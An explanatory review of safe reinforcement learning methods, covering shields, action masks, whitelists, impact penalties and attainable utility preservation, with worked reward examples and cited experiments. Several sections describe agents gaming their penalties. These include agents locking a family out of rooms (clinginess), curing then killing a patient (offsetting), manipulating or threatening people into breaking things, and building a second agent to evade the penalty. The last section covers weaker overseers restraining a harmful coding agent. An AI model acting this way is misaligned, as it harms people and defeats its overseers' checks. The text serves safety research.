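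Learned shields can also cover continuous quantities such as position and speed. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded steps to estimate the set of states where an agent can probably stay safe, and works backwards from there. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights, and that the agent starts with a small set of states already known to be safe. The new set must then be certified on data that wasn't used to build it. When the plan covers several steps, the agent still can't freely combine an action certified for one step with an action certified for the next, because each certificate assumes a suitable continuation.

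Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With each of two learning algorithms, all 30 shielded runs stayed within the limits on position and speed throughout training, compared with 9 of 30 without the shield. Thirty runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. They also adopted the weighted-sum assumption for convenience, not because they thought real machines obey it.

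*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a statistical model of the system's motion, which improves as the agent learns, with a backup policy that takes over when necessary. It proves that the agent stays safe with high probability, provided that the model's margins of error are accurate and the backup policy, calculated beforehand, is safe.

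*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), does not need a model of the environment. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave too little room to stop when it turns red, so they train a network to estimate whether an entire manoeuvre will stay safe. They then multiply the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescale the results. In a simulated city, this reduced violations by 75% to 99%, depending on the map, the comparison and whether the network had been trained beforehand. The tests assumed correct safety rules, error-free sensors and a ready-made set of manoeuvres.

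This method, which Ascari and colleagues call a shield, makes dangerous actions less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose an agent would choose a manoeuvre that is 10% likely to be safe nine times as often as one that is 90% likely to be safe. After the adjustment, it still chooses the more dangerous manoeuvre half the time.

### What has the human approved?

A person who approves a whitelist entry by entry considers each permission, whereas a person who uses a shield approves a requirement, accepts a model, and may never look at the permitted actions. Computing the permissions saves a great deal of work and rules out dangerous actions that a reviewer could easily miss, such as opening the valve at 95 litres. But a wrong requirement or model can affect the permissions in every state, while a wrong entry on a handmade list affects only the cases that entry covers.

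The requirement may be narrower than it sounds. It can miss things nobody thought of, like the aquarium, and it may also exclude some accidents by design. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice, people often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable accidents caused by others don't count, which means a provably safe car can still be in a collision.

An error in the model is harder to notice because the proof remains valid. If water can enter the tank at 3 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres in three seconds and make the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their calculation counts any run that departs from the model as a win for the shield. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the overflow.

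## How much task performance does a whitelist cost?

The performance lost to a whitelist is the value of the best policy without the list minus the value of the best policy within it. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. A 4-step route dirties a carpet and scores 6 points. A 9-step detour keeps the carpet clean and scores 1 point. If the robot's whitelist doesn't include dirtying the carpet, the robot has to take the detour and scores 5 points less.

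A 15-step detour would be worth −5 points, so a robot that is allowed to stand still would do better by not setting out. The whitelist would then lower the robot's score by 6 points, the whole value of the task.

These figures measure only task performance. An owner who values a clean carpet at 20 points gets −14 from the short route and 1 from the detour, so that owner is 15 points better off with the whitelist. An owner who values it at 3 points gets 3 from the short route and is 2 points worse off with the whitelist.

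### What is one more entry worth?

Adding an entry to the whitelist can never lower the best achievable value, because every policy the robot could follow under the shorter list is still available under the longer one.

The longer list may still be less safe, because a robot that is allowed to dirty the carpet will do so to save five steps. The longer list can also slow learning. An untrained robot that picks at random among four steps in every square has a 1 in 262,144 chance of walking the nine-step detour. If its list permits only two steps in each square, including the right one, the chance is 1 in 512.

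How much an entry improves the score depends on what else is on the list. If the short route also goes through a closed door, permitting only the door or only the carpet adds nothing, but permitting both adds 5 points. An owner who tries out entries one at a time could therefore reject both. If there are two equally short carpeted routes, permitting one adds 5 points, and then permitting the other adds nothing.

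Asking the owner about the carpet recovers the 5 points the robot loses to the missing entry if the owner says yes, and nothing otherwise. With an even chance of a yes, asking is worth 2.5 points on average, before counting the owner's time.

### When does a penalty protect the carpet?

Turner's penalty for an unlisted change is a weight w multiplied by the shift in the robot's belief. Suppose crossing the carpet moves 0.7 of the robot's belief from "clean carpet" to "dirty carpet". The short route then scores 6 − 0.7w, while the detour still scores 1. The robot crosses the carpet when 0.7w is less than 5, or when w is below about 7.1.

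Below that threshold, the penalty neither reduces task performance nor protects the carpet. Above it, the robot loses the same 5 points as under a hard restriction. When there is no detour, a hard restriction leaves the robot standing still, but with a penalty the robot crosses as long as 6 − 0.7w is positive, which is true up to a weight of about 8.6. A weight of 8 therefore gives behaviour that many owners would want, since the robot crosses the carpet only when it can't go around. However, only the narrow range of weights between the threshold and about 8.6 produces this behaviour.

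The threshold also depends on the camera. If poor light halves the belief shift to 0.35, the threshold doubles to about 14.3. A weight of 10 would protect the carpet during the day but not in the evening.

### Keeping every action that might be best

A person who knows roughly how valuable each action is can build a whitelist from those estimates, and Abel and colleagues worked out how permissive it has to be. Let Q\*(a) be the true value of taking action a in some state and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(a) be the person's estimate of that value. Assuming no estimate is off by more than β, their rule keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state.

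This rule never removes an optimal action. Let a\* be an optimal action and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

Q_H(a\*) ≥ Q\*(a\*) − β ≥ Q\*(b) − β ≥ Q_H(b) − 2β

The outer two inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than β, and the middle one because a\* is at least as good as b. So the estimate for a\* is within 2β of the highest, and the rule keeps it.

The rule also keeps no action that is worse than 4β below optimal. For any action a that it keeps,

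Q\*(a) ≥ Q_H(a) − β ≥ Q_H(b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(a\*) − 3β ≥ Q\*(a\*) − 4β

The second inequality is the rule itself, and the third holds because b has the highest estimate.

For the owner who values the carpet at 20 points, crossing it is worth −14 and the detour is worth 1, a gap of 15. If the owner's estimates are within 3 points of the truth (β = 3), the gap is larger than 4β = 12, so the rule is certain to remove the crossing. If they are within 4 points (β = 4), the owner might estimate the crossing at −10 and the detour at −3. The difference of 7 is less than 2β = 8, so the crossing stays on the list.

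The estimates have to include the harm. If the owner counts only steps and the goal, the estimate is 6 for the crossing and 1 for the detour, so with β at 1 the rule keeps the crossing and removes the detour.

### Why small losses add up

Abel and colleagues then claimed that the value of the agent's whole policy is always within 4β of the best possible value, but their proof doesn't show this. Q\*(a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after taking a, so the proof only limits the loss from one bad choice followed by optimal actions. The agent can make another bad choice at each later step.

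Suppose a task has one state, and actions A and B both lead back to it. A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Always choosing A has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while choosing B once and then always A has a value of 99. If the person's estimates are within β = 0.25 of the true values, they might be 99.75 for A and 99.25 for B. These differ by exactly 2β, so the rule keeps both actions. An agent that always chooses B gets a total reward of 0, which is 100 below the best value, even though 4β is only 1.

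The correct limit on the loss is 4β/(1 − γ), because the agent loses at most 4β at each step and a loss after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, which gives a total of at most 4β(1 + γ + γ² + …). In the example, the limit equals 100. To keep the loss below 1 point with the same discount factor, the person's estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.0025.

This matters most early in training or when learning fails, since the best policy remains on the list and a good learner should eventually find it. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) requires even the worst return that any choice among the permitted actions could produce to be close to optimal. Computing this worst return is no harder than finding a best policy, because it is the same kind of problem with the values negated. In the one-state example, the worst return with both actions permitted is zero,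 so this test would reject B.

### How restriction speeds up learning

Removing an action that is never useful doesn't lower task performance, and it saves the agent from trying that action. In a test by Abel and colleagues, a taxi had to pick up a passenger in a 10-by-10 grid and deliver them to their destination. A program blocked the taxi from dropping the passenger anywhere else, which made a large part of the state space unreachable. This helped a Q-learning agent earn more reward over the course of training. The benefit was much larger for R-MAX, which deliberately explores whatever it hasn't tried. With blocking, R-MAX solved the task after a few episodes.

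Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, applied the same idea to safety. They call an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best possible return, and they assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest reward. This makes unsafe actions non-permissible, so a correct set of rules removes only actions that the best policy would never use. They wrote short rules by hand for three deterministic tasks and ran each method five times.

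| Task | What the rules forbid | Episodes needed with the rules | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Making the lean worse once the pole has tipped more than 3° and is still tipping | 200 | Not solved by 500 |
| Keeping a car on the road | Steering towards the edge when more than halfway to it | 40 | Struggled to find a solution |
| Flying a bird through gaps between pipes | Flying further from the gap when above or below it | 1,550 | 1,750 |

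The saving in the last task looks small but amounted to more than 20 hours of computing. However, the rules help the agent a lot, because an agent that has to fly back towards the gap whenever it is too high or too low has little left to learn. The learning curves also stop at maximum performance, so they wouldn't show whether an agent later got worse.

The same experiments tested two other shields, and both ended up performing worse than the hand-written rules in all three tasks. One was calculated in advance from a safety requirement, and the other used a model to simulate the consequences of each action. In the bird game, the agent with the simulating shield learned faster than any other but ended up performing worse than even the unrestricted agent. The agent with the precalculated shield never solved the game. Politowicz and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent crediting each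 reward to the action it had proposed, even when the shield had carried out a different one. The differences in performance may therefore reflect how the agents learned as well as how they were restricted.

A rule helps most when it contains part of the solution. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents in a simulated mine where one rule required the pump to run immediately after the water got high. Agents that had to obey this rule learned much faster than an unrestricted agent and one whose shield didn't strictly enforce it. One of the faster agents was allowed to ignore another rule but still always ran the pump on time, which suggests that running it on time was also the best way to earn reward. In the video game Seaquest, agents with a flawed shield still learned faster and did better than agents with none.

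### Can an agent learn the list from penalties?

If nobody removes forbidden actions in advance, the agent can learn to avoid them from penalties. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls this approach fundamentally flawed as a way to learn what is permitted. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, while rewards are often random, and an agent that receives both as one number needs repeated trials to separate them. If the robot's reward for reaching the goal varies between 0 and 20, it learns very little about the carpet from a single trip with a 5-point penalty.

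*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes another problem with training without a mask. When a neural network learns that stepping forward is forbidden in the rooms it has visited, it also becomes less likely to step forward in rooms it hasn't visited, where that step may be allowed and necessary. The probability of the useful step can shrink exponentially. A mask prevents this because the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid the forbidden action.

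### Masking, replacement and projection compared

How a program enforces a whitelist also affects performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a small drone confined to a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, ran each configuration ten times, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. None of the restricted agents violated the safety limits.

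On the drone task, substituting a random safe action worked best on average. The table shows the trained agents' scores (higher is better) for two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3. PPO appears twice because one version could choose any thrust and tilt, while the other chose from a fixed set.

| Algorithm | No restriction | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, any value | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
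| PPO, fixed set | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

The ranking changes from row to row, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The two unrestricted agents with very low scores also had safety violation rates of about 95%, so restriction helped in those two cases by keeping the drone under control. Where the unrestricted agent learned the task and stayed safe, it scored slightly better than all three restricted agents.

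Projection did poorly partly because the actions it substitutes lie on the edge of the permitted set. The drone then tends to end up in a state where few actions are safe, and a few unsafe proposals in a row leave it with almost no choice. It helped to add a small penalty each time the safety check changed an action, especially with projection. With this penalty, and with replacement instead of projection, the fixed-set version of PPO scored −0.11, the same as unrestricted PPO, and its actions hardly ever needed correcting.

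All the methods started training with higher rewards than the unrestricted agents and learned about as fast or faster. But a drone that leaves its safe states also fails at its task, so these tests could not show what happens when unsafe behaviour earns a higher reward.

### How restriction hides better routes

A whitelist can also keep an agent from finding out that a forbidden action is harmless. If the robot's wheels are clean, crossing the carpet does no damage. But a robot that is never allowed to cross it can't find this out, and it loses 5 points on every trip.

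Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues encountered this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies shields that improve during training. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates these from experience and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes, normally assuming the worst values consistent with the data. The standard shield permits actions with a risk of up to 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, it permits those close to the safest. They tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times.

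At first, almost every action looks dangerous, and the shield blocks actions with too little data just as it blocks actions with known risks. In one environment, an ant has to get around a predator that it may slip towards. With single estimates of the probabilities instead of ranges, the ant almost never left its starting area.

To get around this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explored at random, which happened in one step out of 20. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two environments, including the one with the ant. In some others, the first permitted route was good enough and confining exploration made no significant difference. Ignoring the shield removes protection when the agent's actions are likely to be least informed, so this solution is only suitable where an occasional accident is acceptable.

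Changing the shield during training also lowered reward temporarily in three environments. The drop came after the first update, because the agent had adapted to the old shield and now faced what was effectively a new task. In the ant environment, updating every 250 episodes led to a final reward of −10.74, with 9.7% of episodes unsafe, while updating every 1,500 led to 6.17 and 3.7%. In another environment, frequent updates gave the higher reward, so no single schedule was best everywhere. An owner who adds entries to a whitelist during training might see a similar temporary drop, even though adding entries can't lower the best achievable value.

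### When is safety worth giving up reward for?

A restriction doesn't reduce long-run performance if it allows at least one of the best policies and the agent can find that policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a good enough safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone, so the agent can carry out all the safe actions and no others. The best policy with the filter is therefore the best safe policy. Any learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary MDP will find this one, as long as the same filter stays in place afterwards.

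The theorem measures loss against the best *safe* policy. If dirtying the carpet is unacceptable, the best safe policy is worth 1, and the filter loses nothing by that standard. It still loses 5 compared with a robot that may do anything. If the owner wouldn't mind a dirty carpet, a list that forbids it blocks a safe action, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car, with five runs for each method. One filter allowed an action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it prevented every violation. In a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the car with this filter learned much faster than an unfiltered one and ended with a higher score. In a task where the car had to reach a goal, the shortest path often avoided the obstacles anyway, and the filter made little difference to performance. The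 car had little to gain from unsafe driving in either task, and a violation ended the unfiltered car's episode, so it could earn no further reward.

In some tasks, safety and reward conflict. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the example of a car whose reward depends on arriving with enough fuel, while its safety rule concerns only collisions. The agent may accept a small risk of a crash to avoid a change of route that uses a lot of fuel.

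Brorholt and colleagues built an environment around this conflict, in which an agent at a crossroads chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it risks slipping into danger. The unshielded agent earned 9.57 points on average, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With the standard shield, the agent earned 5.12 points and had no unsafe episodes. However well it learned, the shielded agent could not recover the 4.45-point difference without taking the dangerous road.

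In another environment, the agent visits checkpoints close to a source of gravity that can pull it in. Only part of the performance loss there was necessary for safety. The unshielded agent scored 30.35 points, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent scored 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, it scored only 8.27, and 3.9% were unsafe. So the safety requirement accounts for about 10.5 points of the loss, and most of the other 11.6 came from not knowing the environment well enough.

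It is tempting to win back those points by loosening the shield. The less reliable shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built from single estimates often allowed strong rewards. Brorholt and colleagues varied how far ahead the learned shield looked in the gravity environment:

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
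| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Looking only 50 steps ahead brings the reward back to 19.36, almost as high as with the true probabilities, but the agent has an accident about three times as often.

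## What goes wrong when an agent keeps to its list of permitted changes?

An agent can keep to its list of permitted changes and still do harm, which may weaken the case for accepting lower task performance in exchange for safety. Sometimes the penalty for unlisted changes gives the agent a reason to do harm. Turner described many of these failures in the post that proposed the method, and readers added more in the comments.

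### Changes that the penalty misses

Turner's penalty applies when an object changes category. A robot that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive can erase years of photographs, but the drive is still a hard drive, so the robot receives no penalty. Turner did not know how to represent stored information sensibly, even in a latent space. An owner could add the categories "full drive" and "blank drive", but would also have to think of every other way information is stored, such as in the order of a stack of papers.

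Moving an object has the same problem. One commenter pointed out that an agent could drop something where nobody can retrieve it, such as a ring behind a built-in wardrobe, without changing what kind of object it is. Turner hadn't thought of this case, and suggested that the agent's reward function might account for the effort of retrieving things.

The agent also misses slow damage, because it treats small shifts in belief as sensor noise. If a vase wears away and the agent's probability for "vase" falls by 0.01 per step for 70 steps, the agent receives almost no penalty for a total shift of 0.7. Turner expected the problem to disappear in an advanced agent whose beliefs are reliable enough to need no allowance for noise. A simpler remedy is to also compare the agent's beliefs with those of 100 steps ago, which reveals the whole shift. But a longer interval also includes more changes made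 by other people.

The agent can also miss damage by looking away. A robot might start a vase rolling, turn its camera to the wall, and later find shards on the floor. If it treats the shards as a new object, no object has changed category. Turner thought that object tracking would solve most of this, provided the agent also accounts for events out of view. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski worried that a penalty on shifts in belief rewards an agent for learning as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, and saw it as part of the wider problem of giving agents an incentive to form accurate beliefs.

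Finally, the agent's categories can change. In Turner's example, the whitelist omits "floor → tiles", so the agent is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent later comes to see the floor as many separate tiles, it can carry them off one by one without penalty, because each is still a tile. In principle, the same world should get roughly the same score however the agent describes it. But someone has to work out which new categories correspond to the old ones, and Turner thought that even with the right correspondence, it would be hard to prove that the whitelist still meant the same thing.

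Keeping the old categories for the penalty while the agent plans with new ones would avoid this problem, but it would also preserve every mistake in the old ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an advanced system may predict consequences better if it can change how it represents the world. Forbidding such changes may therefore make the agent worse at foreseeing side effects.

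### Delayed effects and offsetting

A robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and three steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Moving the vase doesn't change its category, so the robot is penalized only when the vase breaks. A Q-learning agent can learn not to put the vase there, because its estimates include later penalties. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its size, and a penalty after the task ends isn't counted at all. Demski described an agent that doesn't care if every vase falls over once it has finished the course.

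The agent could instead predict the later effects of each action and be penalized for them immediately. Demski saw a different danger in this, because the agent would also be penalized for the effects of succeeding. Suppose "sick person → healthy person" is on the whitelist. The healthy person will spend decades cooking meals, cutting down trees and making other changes that are not on it. An agent penalized for all of these could cure the patient, collect its reward and then kill the patient, because the death would be one unlisted change that prevented thousands of others.

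Undoing the consequences of one's own task like this is called offsetting. Turner had said that whitelisting avoids it. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted this because the list would have to include every important long-term consequence of the goal, such as longer life expectancy. Turner replied that the problem in the medical example comes from penalizing the agent for what the cured people do. He thought such an agent would be more likely to cure people and then put them in stasis.

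### Clinginess

Turner's original agent is clingy, meaning it has a reason to prevent other people's changes too, because the penalty doesn't depend on who made a change.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points a day and loses 1 point for every unlisted change in the house. The family makes 30 such changes a day by slicing bread, opening letters and so on. If the robot doesn't interfere, it ends the day with −20 points. Locking the kitchen and the study takes time worth 5 points but incurs no penalty, because it doesn't turn any object into something else. If this prevents all 30 changes, the robot ends the day with 5 points, so it locks the doors.

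Lowering the penalty to 0.1 per change removes the incentive, because the robot then loses only 3 points a day to the family's changes. But the robot will then break a vase for any shortcut worth more than 0.1 points. Turner accepted that if the penalty is large relative to the reward, the easiest plan may be to put everything breakable into protected stasis and then do the task. He hoped that a nearly correct reward function and a well-chosen penalty would prevent this.

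Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an exact test for this kind of incentive, which they call interference. They remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward or penalty r that is meant to prevent side effects. The value of a policy π from the starting state is then

W(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

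An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy has a higher W than doing nothing. In the house, ignoring discounting, doing nothing scores −30 and locking the doors scores 0, so the robot would lock the doors even if it had no deliveries to make.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulation in which agents learned to interfere. A dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't shorten the trip. With two of the three measures of change tested, an agent penalized for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

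Demski considered clinginess the most damning of the failures Turner listed. A safeguard should not change the behavior of an AI that already does what people want, but this one would. A sufficiently capable agent might even try to take control of everything within reach to prevent it from changing.

This is hard to fix by penalizing the agent only for effects it is responsible for. Turner, who called this problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", imagined a forest fire that an agent might start directly, by persuading someone to light it, or through a long chain of accidents. If the agent knew every outcome in advance, it chose the fire in each case.

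### Comparing with a world where the agent did nothing

One repair is to estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, known as the inaction baseline, and penalize only the difference. Turner's original post suggested using this baseline to set a quota for each kind of change. If the family would have broken three eggs without the robot, there is no penalty until the fourth broken egg. The quota removes the robot's incentive to stop the family from cooking. But it doesn't distinguish one egg from another, so a robot that prevents the family from breaking an egg may then break one itself without penalty.

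Krakovna and Turner both saw that an inaction baseline could reduce clinginess, but it can also cause offsetting. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put it back on the belt.

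The table shows how the comparison affected an agent that was penalized for making other states of the world harder to reach, with distant states counting for less.

| What the agent's world is compared with | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the dish away | Rescues the vase |
| The agent doing nothing from the start | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
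| The agent doing nothing on its last step only | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase |

None of these agents had a whitelist. An agent with Turner's quota would have no reason to put the vase back, because rescuing a vase doesn't turn it into something else. It would still have a reason to offset a success that leads people to make more changes than they otherwise would, as with the cured patient.

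The inaction baseline also fails when people react to the agent. Suppose a robot takes a vase down from a high shelf to dust it, and the owner decides to smash it. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would still be on the shelf, so the robot is penalized for the owner's decision and has an incentive to prevent it. In his follow-up post, Turner tried comparing against a case where the robot does nothing but the owner behaves as if it had acted. But in that case the vase is still out of the owner's reach and can't be smashed, so the robot is still penalized.

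Turner's final version checks each step of the agent's plan with two simulations. In one, the agent takes the step and then stops for good. In the other, it stops just before the step. This version penalizes an effect only if it appears in the first simulation but not the second, and also happens when the agent carries out the whole plan. Because of the last condition, it doesn't penalize a robot that pushes a vase off a table and reliably catches it, even though stopping between the push and the catch would break the vase.

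In Turner's analysis, this agent incurs a penalty for its own effects but not for what people choose to do. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not the number of people. However, he assumed the agent can identify everyone involved and perfectly predict what they will do.

### Acting through other people

An agent that isn't penalized for what people do can avoid the penalty by getting people to make unlisted changes for it. If a vase is in a robot's way, the robot can get a child to throw it away by saying it is rubbish, or threaten the owner until the owner breaks it.

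Turner concluded that there may be a basic trade-off. Penalizing an agent for everything people do in response to it gives it a reason to restrict them, but without any such penalty, the agent is safe only if it can't manipulate them. To do better, a program would have to distinguish between forcing someone to break a vase and doing something after which they happen to break one. Turner could not see how to make that distinction without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He ended more pessimistic than he began, though he had not worked on the problem for long.

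Krakovna thought the trade-off might be less severe, because putting people in stasis is itself a large effect. An agent penalized for its effects on people might therefore avoid influencing them too much. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

She also argued that a step-by-step comparison misses delayed harm. By the time the vase on the belt breaks, it would break whatever the agent did next. Leaving "vase near belt → vase on belt" off the whitelist would penalize the agent for putting the vase there, but in a vase factory that is part of the job. An agent penalized only for effects it can model also has an incentive to act through chains of events that are too complicated to model. Turner answered that his simulations continue past the current step, so the agent would be penalized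 once for the breakage. He agreed that modelling such effects was a lot to ask, and said he had wanted to see what a solution would look like without practical limits.

Looking ahead does not fully solve the problem, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. When the agent opens the door, a simulation predicts the breakage and the agent receives a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default. Closing the door wouldn't cancel the penalty and would take an extra step, so the agent leaves it open.

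Their 2018 paper had favoured the step-by-step comparison. In 2020 they recommended comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But under that baseline, the agent had put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved, because people want an agent to undo things it did only as a means to its task, such as opening a door, but not the purpose of the task, such as saving a vase. They suggested using a causal model to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal, but had no version for tasks without a definite end.

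Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

### Very capable agents and tasks with many effects

Demski argued more broadly that someone can invent many measures of low impact, and a capable enough AI will find ways to score well on all of them while defeating their purpose. He thought whitelisting might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping at some point before AI reached superintelligence. He also feared that a large literature on keeping robots from breaking vases could falsely convince people that advanced AI is under control, and could one day draw money away from research on existential risk.

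Turner agreed that the method would probably not scale and pointed out that his post said so. He defended publishing it because research advances in small steps, because clinginess had not been obvious to him when he began, and because seeing a plausible idea fail may help readers understand how deep the problem is. He also doubted that anyone willing to switch on a powerful AI because it had a whitelist had been thinking seriously about the risk before. Demski accepted that research has to be incremental and apologised for his tone, but still objected to Turner's confidence that whitelisting contributed to short-term safety.

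Demski was largely right on the technical point. Turner himself worried that an intelligent agent would pursue its goal through permitted changes or exploit technicalities in how objects are recognised. Neither of them had evidence about how such work affects readers or funding.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked whether avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. Tasks like "make money" and "win this war" can't be done without many side effects, so an AI needs a detailed model of its user's values to tell which ones are acceptable. An AI with such a model can also do simpler tasks safely, without a separate penalty for side effects. A whitelist that lets an agent make money must permit moving money from other people's accounts to its owner's, but that change happens whether the agent sells a product or robs a bank.

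Turner replied that Dai was assuming an AI whose values were already right. A limit on impact, like an off switch, is meant for the case where nobody is sure the values are right. That is a good reason for a second line of defence, but it doesn't make a whitelist useful for the tasks Dai named. Another commenter hoped that people could list the effects of a plan and score them, and suggested giving an AI specific military objectives instead of a whole war. Dai doubted that anyone could write such a scoring rule without in effect writing down human values.

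### Measuring what the agent can still achieve

In September 2018, Turner replaced the list of changes with attainable utility preservation. The agent gets some extra goals and pays when an action alters how well it could achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

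Here n is the number of extra goals, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value the agent could get for goal i after taking action a. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the extra goals are to put flowers in the vase and to reach the window. If the robot waits, it could achieve values of 0.90 and 0.80. If it breaks the vase, the values are 0 and 0.80, an average change of 0.45 from waiting. If it takes a step around the vase, they might be 0.89 and 0.81, an average change of 0.01. With λ at 1, and without being told what a vase is, the robot loses 0.45 for breaking the vase and 0.01 for the detour.

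Turner argued in 2019 that impact happens to agents and not to the world. Rearranging stars that no one can ever reach would change the world enormously but affect nobody. Being locked in a room changes hardly any objects but matters a great deal to the person inside. Learning what matter is made of doesn't change how important a $20,000 bonus feels, which suggests the feeling doesn't depend on how a person divides up the world. In his view, people care about preserving objects because of what the objects let them do.

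This explains why a list of object changes misses an erased hard drive or a lost ring. But an agent that preserves its own ability to pursue some arbitrary goals won't necessarily preserve people's ability to pursue theirs. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested this in SafeLife, a game in which living cells form patterns that are easy to disturb. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the researchers separately measured damage to green patterns, which did not affect its reward. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares the agent with an ordinary one trained with the same algorithm.

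| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among a few fragile ones | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among many fragile ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A third agent received a penalty for any difference from the starting state. It caused less damage than Turner's agent in two of the three tasks where nothing else was changing, but when new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned no reward. This failure supports Turner's case against comparing states of the world. But his own agent still caused between a quarter and three quarters of the usual damage, and it stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough.

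The new penalty also compares each action with doing nothing, so it has the same open-door problem. Later critics found that a capable agent can also get around the penalty by building a second agent to pursue the first agent's goals, which leaves the first agent's own measured abilities nearly unchanged.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three practical limits of the original method. Someone has to compute the best achievable value for every extra goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the extra goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and charge the agent when the scores for its action differ from those for a cautious default. After each step they adjust the weight:

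λ ← λ + η (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the step caused harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.5, each harmful step raises the weight λ by 0.475 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.025. The weight therefore stays level when one step in 20 does harm.

Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, provided a cautious enough agent does no harm. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent with harmful aims, and the measured rates of harm came close to the targets. But the method depends on someone noticing the harm soon after each step. If nobody discovers the erased hard drive until the following month, the weight goes down when it should go up.

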